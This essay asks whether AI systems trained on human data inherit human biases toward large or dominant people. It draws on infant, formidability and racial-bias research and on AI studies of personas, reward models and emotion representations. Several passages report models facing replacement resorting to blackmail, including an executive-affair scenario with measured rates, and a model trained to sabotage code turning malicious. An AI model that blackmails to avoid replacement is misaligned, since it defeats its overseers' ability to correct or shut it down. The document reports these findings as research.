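# Would Advanced AI Treat Imposing Agents as More Important or More Threatening?

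## How people judge size, strength and status

People tend to treat large, strong or dominant-looking individuals as more dangerous and higher in rank. Psychologists have found signs of this tendency in infants who cannot yet talk and in adults who guess a stranger's height from a photograph of his hand. Developers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on enormous amounts of human writing, pictures and feedback, and some of these systems' tasks involve assessing people. Whether such a system would share the human tendency depends largely on how "share" is defined.

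Suppose an AI system controls the front door of an office building at night. It has a camera and a speaker, and it can unlock the door or call a human guard. Two men arrive ten minutes apart, wearing identical coats. Both have forgotten their badges, and they give the same explanation in the same tone of voice. The first man is 5 feet 5 inches tall and slight. The second is 6 feet 4 inches tall, broad and muscular. He is an imposing agent, meaning a person, animal, robot or AI whose size, strength, bearing or rank makes others inclined to yield to it.

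The system might treat the bigger visitor as a threat, keeping the door shut and calling the guard. Or it might treat him as important, opening the door sooner and calling him "sir". Both would be biases about size, but the first would hurt him and the second would help him. The system might also treat both visitors exactly alike despite having learned a strong statistical link between big men and danger.

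A bias of this kind can appear in association, prediction, judgment or action. An association links two ideas. In the door system, descriptions of large men lie closer to words like "dangerous" or "boss" than descriptions of small men do. A prediction forecasts how people will react. Asked which visitor other people would step aside for in a narrow corridor, the system names the larger one, and it is probably right. A judgment is the system's own verdict, such as logging the larger man as the greater security risk or guessing that he is a company director. An action is how the system treats visitors at the door. If it also negotiated parking fees, giving the bigger man a bigger discount would be an action too.

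Bias at one level does not guarantee bias at the next. For example, a doorman can know that crowds part for tall men and still check everyone's identity card. The experiments on humans test different levels, so readers can easily mistake a finding about prediction for one about behaviour.

### Infants and the larger block

Infants make something like the corridor prediction before their first birthday. In *Big and Mighty*, Thomsen and colleagues (2011) showed them cartoons of a large block and a small block, each with an eye and a mouth. The infants first watched each block cross a platform alone, in opposite directions, so that each seemed to be trying to reach the far side. Then the blocks met in the middle, bumped into each other and backed off several times. In one ending, the small block bowed down and slid aside to let the large one pass. In the other, the large block bowed down and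 let the small one pass.

The method assumes that infants look longer at events they did not expect. Sixteen infants aged 11 to 16 months looked for an average of 20.0 seconds when the large block gave way and 12.0 seconds when the small one did. A second experiment, with 64 infants, examined the age at which infants begin to expect the small block to give way. The 8-month-olds showed no sign of this expectation (6.0 seconds and 8.2 seconds, in the same order, a difference that is if anything in the opposite direction). The 10-month-olds looked for 21.7 and 14.4 seconds, and the 12- to 13-month-olds for 29.0 and 18.0 seconds.

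A large block that bows also creates more movement on the screen than a small one, so the researchers ran three control experiments that kept the movement but removed the conflict. When each block bowed alone on the stage, infants looked at both for about the same time (6.9 and 6.3 seconds). Looking times also didn't differ reliably when one block bowed behind the other's back, or when a faceless block slid past another that was lying down. The size of the bowing block affected looking time only when two agents had conflicting goals.

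Groups of sixteen are small, and the 10-month result is only just statistically significant. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025), a replication across many laboratories, also found evidence against a related claim, that infants prefer a character who helps another one up a hill. That project did not test size, and the size result has more support from other studies. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich (2022), in *Dominance in Humans*, review several studies in which infants between 6 and 10 months use size, strength and similar cues to predict who will get a contested object. The infants use these cues as a heuristic, a quick rule that replaces a harder judgment with an easy cue.

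Infants also use cues other than size to judge dominance. In *Infants infer third-party social dominance relationships based on visual access*, they expected an agent with allies to prevail only if the allies could see the conflict. But young infants do not respond to every sign of dominance. *Toddlers' sensitivity to dominance traits from faces* describes earlier work in which infants of 7 to 8 months did not look longer at dominant faces than at others, although they did respond to how trustworthy a face looked.

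In the block experiments, infants predicted the outcome of a conflict between others. Their looking times don't show whether they feared the large block or would have moved aside for it themselves.

### Dangerous men seem bigger

In adults, some of the best-known experiments test the reverse inference, from danger to size. They concern formidability, which is how able an agent is, or seems, to win a physical fight. Many things affect it, including strength, health, weapons and nearby friends, and a person who must choose quickly between fighting and running has no time to add them up. *Weapons Make the Man (Larger)* (Fessler, Holbrook and Snyder, 2012) proposed that the mind keeps a single, constantly updated summary of these factors as an imagined body, so that a more dangerous opponent seems bigger and more muscular, whatever makes him dangerous.

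Researchers asked 424 American adults to guess the heights of four men from photographs that showed only a hand holding an object. The researchers rotated the objects among men with nearly identical hands, so that no particular hand could explain the result. On average, participants guessed that the men holding a handgun were 69.45 inches tall and the men holding a power drill were 68.03 inches tall. Their guesses for men holding a small saw or a caulking gun fell in between. In a repeat with a bigger revolver, participants again judged the gun holders taller than the men with the drill or the caulking gun, but not reliably taller than men with a large handsaw, which other participants had rated the most lethal of the tools.

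People might judge gun holders to be larger simply because films often show huge men with guns, or because a heavy pistol takes some strength to fire. To test this, the team replaced the gun with a kitchen knife, which needs little strength and which 71% of a separate sample associated mainly with women. The comparison object was a builder's paintbrush, which 92% associated with men. Participants still judged the person holding the knife to be taller, at 68.64 inches against 68.07. Real height differences don't explain the gun result either, because gun owners were no taller than other people in two of the team's own surveys.

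These effects are small. The typical difference is between half an inch and an inch and a half, while the guesses for any one object had a standard deviation of nearly three inches. The effects also show only an association. The theory predicts both that dangerous men seem bigger and that bigger men seem dangerous, but the photographs of hands test only the first claim, and the second is the one relevant here.

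### Height and rank

Size goes with rank as well as danger, and here the world supplies part of the pattern. Taller people earn more, do better in their professions and win elections more often, as Fessler and colleagues note in summarising earlier research. Somebody who guesses that the taller of two strangers is the boss may therefore be relying on a true statistic. (It may be a statistic that voters and employers created by preferring tall candidates, in which case the guess is accurate and the habit is still at work.)

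True statistics don't fully explain why people associate size with status. *Looming large in others' eyes* (Holbrook, Fessler and Navarrete, 2016) collects older findings in which the perceived size of the same person changes with their rank. Students guessed that a man was taller when an experimenter introduced him as a professor than when he was introduced as a student. People also overestimated their own height after experimenters led them to feel powerful, which is hard to attribute to ignorance of the facts.

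The link is also weaker, or absent, for women. *Third-Party Perceptions of Male and Female Status* (2022) used anger as an indirect measure of status, because earlier work had shown that people expect high-status people to show anger more freely. Participants in the United States (451) and India (378) read about a man or woman being thwarted by someone of the same sex, then estimated how much anger that person would feel and how much they would show. In both countries, participants expected stronger men to show more anger than weaker men, but not to feel more. A woman's strength made no significant difference, but her physical attractiveness did. If the two visitors at the door were women, the human data would give much less reason to expect the larger one to gain in rank.

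### Dominance and prestige

Status, a person's standing in a group, can come from dominance or prestige. Dominance is rank gained by force or threat, while prestige is rank that others freely give to someone for skill or knowledge. *Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates dominance with Henry Ford II, who ran the Ford company partly by terrifying his staff and liked to remind them whose name was on the building. Its example of prestige is the investor Warren Buffett, whom other business leaders travel to Nebraska to consult. An AI system might admit an imposing visitor for either reason, because he seems risky to refuse or because his word seems to deserve respect.

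The same paper tests whether both routes work among ordinary people. The researchers put 191 students into 36 same-sex groups of strangers. Each student privately ranked fifteen items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by their usefulness after a crash landing on the moon. The group then had twenty minutes to agree on a joint ranking, with a small cash bonus for a good one. Afterwards the students rated one another's dominance, using statements such as "I am afraid of him/her", and prestige, using statements such as "I respect and admire him/her".

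The researchers measured each student's influence in two ways. They used group members' impressions of who had led and who had high status, and, as a behavioural measure, how close the group's final ranking came to the one the student had written down beforehand. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

| Correlation with | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|
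| Influence as group members saw it | .68 | .57 |
| Influence on the group's actual ranking | .17 | .17 |
| How much group members liked the person | −.06 | .73 |

Dominance and prestige were almost unrelated (a correlation of .01). Students who scored higher on either one tended to have more influence, but only prestige was linked to being likeable. In a second study, people watched video clips of the groups while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They looked longer at dominant students and at prestigious ones than at the rest. Looking time is about the closest this research comes to measuring whether people treat someone as important.

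Dominance correlated at .68 with the students' ratings of influence but at only .17 with the behavioural measure of influence. Part of this gap is an artefact, because the same students rated both dominance and influence. When outside observers rated influence instead, its correlation with dominance fell to .57. The behavioural measure is also demanding, because a student had to abandon an answer already on paper. Even so, anyone who had only the ratings would probably overestimate how much frightening people influenced the group. The same caution will apply when an AI system describes an imposing person as powerful.

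Some researchers doubt that dominance gains adults much influence. They think people grant influence to those who seem competent and generous, and resist bullies. In a large 2020 survey by Durkee and co-workers, covering many countries, people thought that the ability to harm others added little or nothing to a person's influence once the ability to benefit others was accounted for. Zeng and colleagues reply in their review that the survey's wording for "social influence" already suggested prestige, and that some translations used a word for prestige outright. The objection is fair, but it comes from supporters of the theory, since Cheng and Henrich co-wrote both the review and the moon experiment. Zeng and colleagues' own reanalysis still gave dominance a smaller role than prestige.

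In the moon experiment, students counted as dominant if other students reported fearing them, whatever the cause, so the measure did not capture body size. Other evidence links dominance to size, including studies in Zeng and colleagues' review in which people who looked physically formidable had more dominance, in both small-scale and large-scale societies. Dominance is also associated with an expansive stance, a downward tilt of the head and a lowered voice, while prestige is associated with a smile with the head tilted up.

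### When size means threat and when it means esteem

If people associate a large body with both threat and prestige, the two associations will sometimes conflict, because people who frighten others often have little prestige. Holbrook and colleagues used American racial stereotypes to create this conflict. In their first study, 249 American adults read about a man who accidentally bumps into a stranger in a bar and receives a stream of insults. For some participants the man had a stereotypically White name, such as Connor, and for others a stereotypically Black name, such as Jamal. Participants then guessed his height and build, how prone he was to violence, and how successful, influential and respected he was.

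Participants imagined the men with Black names as larger, more aggressive and lower in status than the men with White names. The larger they imagined a man with a White name, the higher the status they gave him (a correlation of .45), whereas men with Black names were given lower status the larger they were imagined to be (−.18). The paper's interpretation is that the mind uses the same image of size to represent both status and danger, and that danger takes precedence whenever it is in question.

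The follow-up studies support this only in part. When the story described the man as a convicted violent offender, participants imagined him as larger than when they had no such information. When it described him as a successful local business owner, the increase was too small to rule out chance. The paper attributes this to a rather bland description of success, which may be right. For now, the evidence that people imagine dangerous men as larger is stronger than the evidence that they imagine respected men as larger. A third study compared Asian and Hispanic names and found a positive link between size and status for the Asian names (.23) and no clear link for the Hispanic names (.08), but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

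Research on faces found a similar structure. Oosterhof and Todorov, in *The Functional Basis of Face Evaluation* (2008), collected ratings of faces on many traits and found that two dimensions accounted for roughly four fifths of the variation. The first was valence, which is close to how trustworthy or well-meaning a face looks. The second was dominance, meaning that a face or body looks like that of someone who could impose their will. A heavy jaw can make a friendly person look like a protector, but in this valence-dominance model, a face looks threatening when it combines high dominance with low valence.

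The model helps explain the role of the names in the bar story. People seem to use a man's imagined size to judge how much he could do, and their beliefs about his intentions determine whether that counts for or against him. The larger visitor's build may therefore help or harm him at the door, depending on what else the observer believes. In a test that varied only his height, the two effects could cancel out on average.

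### Accuracy and racial distortion

Some of these impressions are fairly accurate, including judgments of a man's strength from a photograph. *Racial Bias in Judgments of Physical Size and Formidability* (Wilson, Hugenberg and Rule, 2017) cites earlier work in which estimates of strength correlated with measured strength at .71 when people saw the whole person, .66 when they saw only the body and .45 when they saw only the face. An observer who rates the 6-foot-4 man as the stronger of the two visitors is probably right, but the man's height is poor evidence of whether he intends any harm.

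Judgments that are accurate in this way can still be systematically wrong. In April 2014 a Milwaukee police officer shot and killed Dontre Hamilton, an unarmed Black man, and later testified that Hamilton "most definitely would have overpowered" him. The medical examiner recorded that Hamilton was 5 feet 7 and weighed 169 pounds. Wilson and colleagues ran seven studies to look for a general bias, which one case cannot establish.

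In one study, participants judged 90 young quarterbacks from photographs of their faces. A recruiting website listed the players' real heights and weights. Participants guessed that the Black players were about an inch taller and four pounds heavier than the White players, but the White players were actually slightly larger on average. Participants' height guesses were unrelated to the players' actual heights, though their weight guesses did track actual weight. Another study used Black and White professional prospects matched on how many times they could bench-press 225 pounds. Participants still rated the Black players as stronger, at 4.92 against 4.41 on a seven-point scale.

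In a further study, participants imagined a fight with each quarterback and rated how capable he would be of hurting them. After controlling for the players' actual height and weight, Black players averaged 4.42 on an eight-point scale and White players 3.91. In later studies, the distorted impressions of size contributed to participants' willingness to justify police force against Black suspects. These were judgments about someone else's hypothetical actions, so they don't show what the participants would do themselves. Average body size in the population doesn't explain the error, because in the national health survey cited in the paper, White American men are on average a centimetre taller than Black American men and weigh the same.

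One explanation for why people make this mistake so reliably compares threat detection to a smoke alarm. Going off over burnt toast is a nuisance, but staying silent in a fire is a disaster, so a sensible designer accepts many false alarms. Stereotypes then determine which people set off the alarm. These false alarms are minor for the observer, but they harm the men who are misjudged, and one led to Hamilton's death.

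### How AI systems learn from people

The system at the door would most likely run on a vision-language model, which relates images to text or answers questions about images. A language model works with text alone. Developers train both in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of human data, such as the next word on a web page or the caption of a photograph. This data includes stories about hulking villains and towering kings.

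In the second stage, post-training, developers shape the model with example answers, people's ratings of its replies or automatic rewards, usually so that it behaves as a helpful assistant. The model can also take on a persona, a character that its instructions or training give it. The same model controlling the same door might well treat a tall man differently as a "courteous concierge" than as a "suspicious night guard". A link between size and danger could come from the pretraining data, from raters who hold the stereotype, or from one sentence in the night guard's instructions, and observing what the model does with the lock would not be enough to tell which.

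## The case that AI trained on human data picks up these judgments

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting human writing, and the model predicts it better if it learns how people react to imposing figures, whether or not those reactions are sensible. Developers then train the model to be an assistant. The people who write its example answers and rate its replies tend to react in much the same way as everyone else, so they may reinforce those reactions.

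The claim about prediction is close to certain. The doubtful part is the move from predicting a reaction to having one.

### What the prediction loss rewards

At each point in a pretraining text, the model gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training process compares this forecast with the word that really came next and computes a penalty, called the loss:

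loss = −log P(next word | all the words so far)

The vertical bar means "given". The loss is zero if the model gave the actual word a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability shrinks. Training adjusts the model to minimize its average loss over an enormous amount of text. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, notes that predicting from all the earlier words in this way gives the lowest loss on average. A model can therefore lower its loss by using any earlier word that helps it predict the next one, and "tall" can be such a word.

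Suppose a collection of stories contains many scenes in which a stranger enters a room, half of the strangers are tall and half are short, and the people in the room step back from 30% of the tall ones and 10% of the short ones. A model that uses height can match those rates, whereas one that ignores height can do no better than predict a 20% chance of stepping back for every stranger.

| Stranger | Share of scenes with "stepped back" | Forecast ignoring height | Forecast using height |
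|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Short | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Average loss (natural logarithm) | | 0.500 | 0.468 |

Using height cuts the loss on one kind of scene by about 6%. The gain is small, but training repeats the adjustment wherever such scenes occur.

This calculation depends only on what the writers wrote, not on whether tall strangers are dangerous. If the writers shared the error that Wilson and colleagues found in people judging Black and White quarterbacks, a model would lower its loss by learning that error too.

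A model that learns from human writing that people step back from a tall stranger would also learn the exceptions. If the stranger walks into a police station, the desk sergeant probably doesn't step back. If the scene comes from an essay on prejudice against large men, the next paragraph probably criticises whoever stepped back. Human writing contains a lot of this criticism, and a good predictor learns it along with the bias. People also learn both, and many can explain a stereotype while acting on it. Pretraining therefore leaves a model with many reactions to tall strangers, each suited to a different context, and the contexts developers create later will affect which one appears.

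### Rank and coercion in the training text

Human writing records how people bargain, command and threaten, as well as how they react to one another's bodies. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) argues that language models absorb the full range of human interactions, including coercive ones. The paper begins with simulations in which models facing restriction or replacement resorted to blackmail. Sornette and colleagues think the models generalised from treaties, lawsuits, trade disputes and news reports, in which people with leverage often use it, although commentators often treated the blackmail as a malfunction.

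The argument relies on Alan Fiske's theory that human relationships take four basic forms. People can share as members of one group, rank one another by authority, take turns as equals, or trade at a price. Under authority, subordinates defer to superiors, who owe them guidance and protection. Blackmail combines the force of authority with trade, since the blackmailer makes the victim pay for silence.

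Most everyday writing is cooperative, and training on human ratings makes models more cooperative still. But Sornette and colleagues hold that this training mainly changes how prominent each pattern of behaviour is and doesn't remove any, so the harsher ones can return when the stakes are high and there are few ways out. On this view, the door system from the previous section might treat both visitors politely on an ordinary night and favour the imposing one only under pressure, for instance if he threatened to have it switched off.

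The paper interprets other people's experiments and reports no measurements of its own. Its theory is also hard to refute, because it can explain both politeness and blackmail as learned patterns. It does propose that developers publish profiles of how their models perform across the four kinds of relationship, which would at least provide a way to test the theory.

The account also concerns rank and leverage more than size. A broad-shouldered man without a badge has no authority over who comes through a door. A story about a threat includes someone who makes it and someone who gives in, so a model that learns the exchange learns both roles. Sornette and colleagues are mostly concerned with models that threaten people, but an assistant that yields to threats would fit their theory equally well.

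### The assistant as a character

The part an assistant plays may depend on the character its developers have given it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a pretrained model to an author who has learned to write many characters, including real people, fictional heroes and film robots. Post-training selects one of them, the Assistant, and fills in its personality. All three researchers work at Anthropic, and they think that a user talking to its assistant, Claude, is mostly talking to this character.

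Each training example works as evidence about who the Assistant is. If developers train a model to slip security holes into users' code when they haven't asked for them, the model also starts to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who would sabotage code without being told to is malicious. The same training doesn't have this broad effect when the request explicitly asks for insecure code, because obeying that request isn't a sign of malice. They compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

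Assistants also show human traits that developers probably didn't train on purpose. Claude has explained sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues cite work that found a scale inside models that runs from un-Assistant-like to Assistant-like characters, with the Assistant close to helpful, professional humans. The scale existed before post-training. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, says the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that is not human-like, even if it tried.

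If this is right, a model could acquire a bias about size without any training examples about size. When developers reward courtesy, discretion and good judgment, the model would learn to imitate a kind of person who has those traits, perhaps an experienced hotel concierge, including how a concierge treats a commanding guest.

The persona account predicts that an assistant will resemble some character from human culture, not necessarily the average person. Some of those characters, such as an experienced concierge, are not intimidated by large men. The Assistant is also an AI, and models draw on chatbots, video game characters and film computers when they write it. HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is not intimidated by large men either. An assistant therefore seems less likely to inherit fear of a visitor's size than deference to his rank, unless its instructions call for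 a fearful character, such as a nervous night guard.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. They also warn that their evidence may make the theory look stronger than it is, because features that a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to find than features it develops later.

### Raters and reward models

Post-training brings in human judgment more directly. Someone might write a model answer in which the assistant addresses a general more respectfully than a private, or a rater comparing two short stories might prefer the one in which the bodyguard is enormous. Without thinking about bias, these people would slightly reinforce the model's tendency to associate rank with respect and size with power.

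Developers usually also train a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers in place of a human rater. It typically starts out as a pretrained language model and inherits biases from it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma model families. The Llama reward models favoured words related to agency (roughly, getting ahead), while the Gemma ones favoured words related to communion (getting along). The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language models, including in the probabilities they gave to words.

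This is good evidence that a preference can pass from pretraining into the system that scores answers. The study compared broad values, so it doesn't show whether a preference for powerful-looking people passes on in the same way. The section on larger models and further training returns to the relative influence of the training stages.

### Does training matter more than the machine?

Scott Viteri's essay *Nature < Nurture for AIs* (2023) makes the broadest version of the case. Viteri argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, the training data and procedure matter more than the transistors, the learning algorithm or the network design. In his view, an AI that somehow had a human childhood, with a loving family and playmates, would not be fundamentally alien.

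Viteri's main argument is that only a narrow range of minds work well. Accurate image-recognition networks tend to develop the same internal features, such as detectors for curves. Viteri argues that values are built out of concepts, so whatever pushes capable minds towards the same concepts should also push them towards similar values. Viteri even expects that octopuses that had invented modern AI would have reasonably human values, because they would have needed to cooperate on an enormous scale to build the factories and supply chains.

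This supports the idea that AI inherits a size bias less than the title suggests. If training data shapes an AI's values, the AI may well pick up a bias in that data. But if usefulness shapes them, the bias should last only where it is useful, and a rule of thumb for avoiding physical fights is of little use to a system without a body. The argument about octopuses could even imply that capable AI systems will lose the bias.

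In the discussion below the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that the learning algorithm matters a great deal. He argued that a child says "I'm hungry" when hungry, while a model trained purely to predict says it where other people would be likely to say it. If programmers gave such a model an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal because it doesn't help predict what others say. Viteri answered that training a model to act and then learn from what it observes could avoid the problem, but accepted that this is not standard training.

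By the end of the exchange, Viteri was claiming only that nurture matters more than nature above some level of competence. Without a figure for that level, the claim is very hard to test, because a defender can always say a counterexample falls below it.

### Predicting fear and being afraid

Byrnes's point about "I'm hungry" also applies to "I'm afraid of that man", which makes it the main objection to the whole case. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate it in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of advanced AI. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict every drunk in a particular bar. She does not become drunk herself, and her predictions would get worse if she did, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. People can predict anger by feeling a little of it themselves,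 since human brains are alike. A language model starts out nothing like a human brain, so it can't use this shortcut.

The same reasoning applies to size. A model that treated every tall character as a threat would mispredict characters who don't fear a tall man, such as a boxer, a bouncer or his mother. To achieve low loss, the model has to represent which characters fear which others, and a fear of its own would make its predictions less accurate.

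This argument is strong for drunkenness but weaker for bias. Drunkenness would spoil all of the actress's work, whereas a slight lean towards "tall means dangerous" does damage only where the text indicates otherwise. Where the text gives no hint about who is watching, the typical human reaction is the best available forecast. The door system may be in this situation when it must supply the next word after "Male, 6 ft 4, no badge. Risk level:" in its log. If human guards tend to write "high" after such a description, then "high" is a good prediction, and once the system writes it, it is also the system's judgment.

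The clearest evidence on how models process other people's fear comes from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, with a character who felt that emotion. For each emotion, they recorded the model's internal activity on those stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. This gave them a pattern they could look for in other texts or strengthen artificially.

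Some of the researchers' findings favour the objection. The model used much the same patterns for story characters, users and the Assistant, and they found no lasting emotional state that belonged to the Assistant. The model also represented the speakers' emotions separately. When a wildly excited user wrote to the Assistant, the "calm" pattern was almost absent from the user's message but appeared in the reply. A model can evidently represent an agitated person without making the Assistant agitated. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes the same point about fear, which a model may attribute to a fictional character, a user or a persona.

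Other results are harder to reconcile with the objection. In one test, a cheerful user reported taking Tylenol, feeling great and wanting more. When the researchers raised the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" pattern grew stronger, although the user still expressed no fear. The pattern was responding to danger in the situation, and a size bias would require the same kind of response.

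The patterns also affect behaviour. In a simulated office, an early version of the model learned that a new system would replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It used blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised the rate to 72%, and strengthening "calm" lowered it to zero. In a separate test, strengthening "afraid" made the Assistant's replies to users harsher.

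*Functional Emotion Without Character* replies that such interventions do not show that the model has emotions of its own. Concepts help a model predict text, so changing a concept will naturally change the text. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) adds that sorting situations and shaping outputs are only a small part of what emotions do. Both points are reasonable, but a door system that opens for one man and not for the other is biased whether or not it has emotions.

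The actress can go home sober because she has a life apart from the role. A model that acts by generating text may have no such separation between its own reactions and its character's. If it controls the lock by writing "open" or "keep shut", then predicting what its character would do and deciding what to do are the same step. In response to the objection that a model is "just" simulating a character, Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the model does its work by playing the Assistant, so whatever influences the character also influences the work.

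An experiment in Marks and colleagues' essay suggests that a model's preferences can affect its predictions. A user writes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 will get a harmless probability puzzle if a coin lands heads and a request to help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result, and the model must continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the model typically gave the two sides about even odds across fifty such messages. Post-training had taught the model what the Assistant likes, and this affected how it predicted the coin flip.

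Marks and colleagues give several explanations for the result, including that the underlying model has acquired its own preferences. They leave open whether something other than the character sometimes drives an assistant's behaviour. If it does, we could not reliably predict what that other thing would do from how the Assistant treats tall visitors, and the argument that shared concepts do not bring shared reactions would regain much of its force.

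An assistant that mostly acts in character could still inherit these judgments from human data, even if the model is like an actress playing a part. But the character itself must respond to size, not just know that other people do. A tall man at the door would have to affect the Assistant somewhat as the larger dose of Tylenol did in the study by Sofroniew and colleagues. They did not test this, since they did not vary anyone's height.

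## The case that shared concepts do not bring shared reactions

The argument from human data covers only systems that learn from people. A broader argument would cover any capable AI, even one that had never read a novel. It starts from the idea that intelligent minds studying the same world end up dividing it into similar things. A mind's set of concepts is called its ontology, and the argument moves from a shared ontology to a shared reaction:

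1. Capable minds that learn about the same world converge on similar concepts.
2. "Large", "strong" and "threatening" are among those concepts.
3. So a capable AI will react to imposing agents as people do.

The conclusion needs the premise that anyone who has the concept also has the reaction, and the first two lines don't supply it. A vet can know exactly which smells make a dog bristle and feel nothing on smelling them. Still, the inference is stronger than this example suggests, because calling a man "threatening" seems both to describe him and to advise caution about him.

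### Why other minds might share the concept of size

The first step relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed. An abstraction here is a summary that keeps what is useful for prediction and drops the rest. The hypothesis holds that the world is structured in a way that makes some summaries so useful that very different minds will adopt them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth writes that if the hypothesis holds, most human concepts have a faithful and fairly short translation into a powerful AI's own terms. If it fails badly, an AI told to protect humans might protect something that only it would call "human". He puts the chance that it fails badly at about 10–20%.

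*Natural Latents* (2025) makes the idea precise. A latent variable is something a mind infers instead of observing directly. For two observations, X₁ and X₂, a latent L counts as natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L). Once a mind knows L, neither observation helps it predict the other.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out L, and so is X₂ alone.

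Body size roughly meets both conditions. People with long shoes tend to have long sleeves, mostly because both go with a large body. An observer who already knows a man's size learns little about his sleeves from his shoes, and either one alone gives a fair estimate of his size. The intuition in the paper is that a system with limited capacity will tend to store the mediating variable, because it is the smallest one that accounts for the correlation. A system that must work with missing inputs will tend to track whatever can be estimated from many of them. Both reasons to represent a man's size would apply to a door camera with a poor view of his legs.

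Where these conditions hold, they guarantee that one agent can in principle translate the other's concept into its own. Strength is also a plausible natural latent, and perhaps hostility is too, since a raised voice and a clenched fist tend to occur together. But the conditions describe only how variables predict one another, not what an agent wants, so a burglar and a security guard could share every natural latent in a building and still want different things.

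Wentworth doesn't take the third step either. In the discussion under the essay, he says he doesn't expect today's training methods to reliably give an AI whatever goal its builders choose. He thinks shared concepts make it possible to specify a goal for an AI, but that somebody still has to find a way to install it.

### A concept that contains a reason to act

Philosophers call concepts like "threatening" thick because they both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls a man threatening but sees no reason at all to be careful seems to have misunderstood the word. According to this argument, an AI that really shares the concept must also share the evaluation, and with it at least part of the reaction.

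The way minds form concepts might support this. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), an essay critical of Wentworth's hypothesis, suggests that mice have a concept for the vibrations of a cat approaching from behind because the concept helps them avoid being eaten. If minds form concepts to serve their goals, a mind with the concept of a threat probably has something to protect.

The same essay contains a good counterexample, although it uses the example for another purpose. Honeybees dance to tell other bees that there are flowers 40 metres away. People who wanted to understand bees worked out what the dance means after years of study, and they now have the bees' concept without any desire for nectar. A language model's position with human fear is similar, because its training rewards it for predicting what people find threatening, whether or not anything threatens the model.

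Calling someone "threatening" also leaves open who is in danger. A boxing commentator in a safe seat can correctly call a heavyweight's left hook threatening. Similarly, an AI could judge accurately that a visitor is threatening to a person of average build, but that gives the AI a reason to act only if it is in danger itself or has been made to care about somebody who is. A well-designed door system would care about the people in the building, so it would have a reason for caution, but only as strong a reason as the danger warranted. People's alarm at large bodies, however, is often out of proportion to any danger.

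### Doubts about convergence

Some critics also reject the first step, that AI would share human concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that two minds share concepts almost entirely because they have similar senses, surroundings, limits (on memory, for instance) and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", however long it looks at the sky.

The essay illustrates the effect of goals with a hypothetical game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels. A program moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. It earns a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, the program can store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels. If training penalises long programs, the program will probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", which make the rules much shorter.

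A second program plays on the same grid with the same memory limit, but earns points for white pixels around the edge and black ones in the central 4-by-4 square. The concept "top half" doesn't help it score. It would form "edge" and "middle" instead, so the two programs would divide the same grid differently.

This is a thought experiment, and nobody trained the programs. In the comments, a defender of the hypothesis replied that it applies to minds with broad abilities, and that a system built for one narrow task can manage with a few of the natural concepts. Differences in senses also matter less as abilities grow. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but found both concepts useful once science advanced. The defender agreed that the hypothesis would be false if broadly capable minds with different goals failed to converge.

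The reply works well for size, because almost any system that moves objects or deals with people needs to know how big things are. The criticism applies more strongly to "threatening". A system that loses nothing in an attack has about as little use for that concept as the second program has for "top half", unless it needs to predict people's behavior.

The dispute matters less than it seems for language models, because they learn from human descriptions of the world and so would pick up human concepts even if no concepts were more natural than others. The overlap between current models' concepts and people's is therefore weak evidence about an AI trained on something else.

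### Knowing which men are intimidating

Yudkowsky's doubts are mainly about the second step. In a 2022 passage that Wentworth quotes, he wrote that an AI's thoughts would be alien "on a staggering scale". His comment under Wentworth's essay is milder and more useful here, because in it he separates concepts by what they are for.

He would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI, since "electron" is useful purely for predicting the natural world. He expects less overlap in concepts about what an agent can do, and the least in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on how the mind using them works. His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand", since whether a proof is easy depends on the reader as well as the proof. An AI with nothing like mental effort might have no such concept, and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods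 works on them.

The words people use for imposing agents fall at different points on this scale. "Large" is close to "electron", because people can check it with a tape measure. "Strong" is partly about action, since whether someone is "strong enough to force this door" depends on the door and on who is holding it shut. "Intimidating" is reflective, because people often decide whether a man is intimidating by noticing their own unease, and an AI that feels no unease can't do that.

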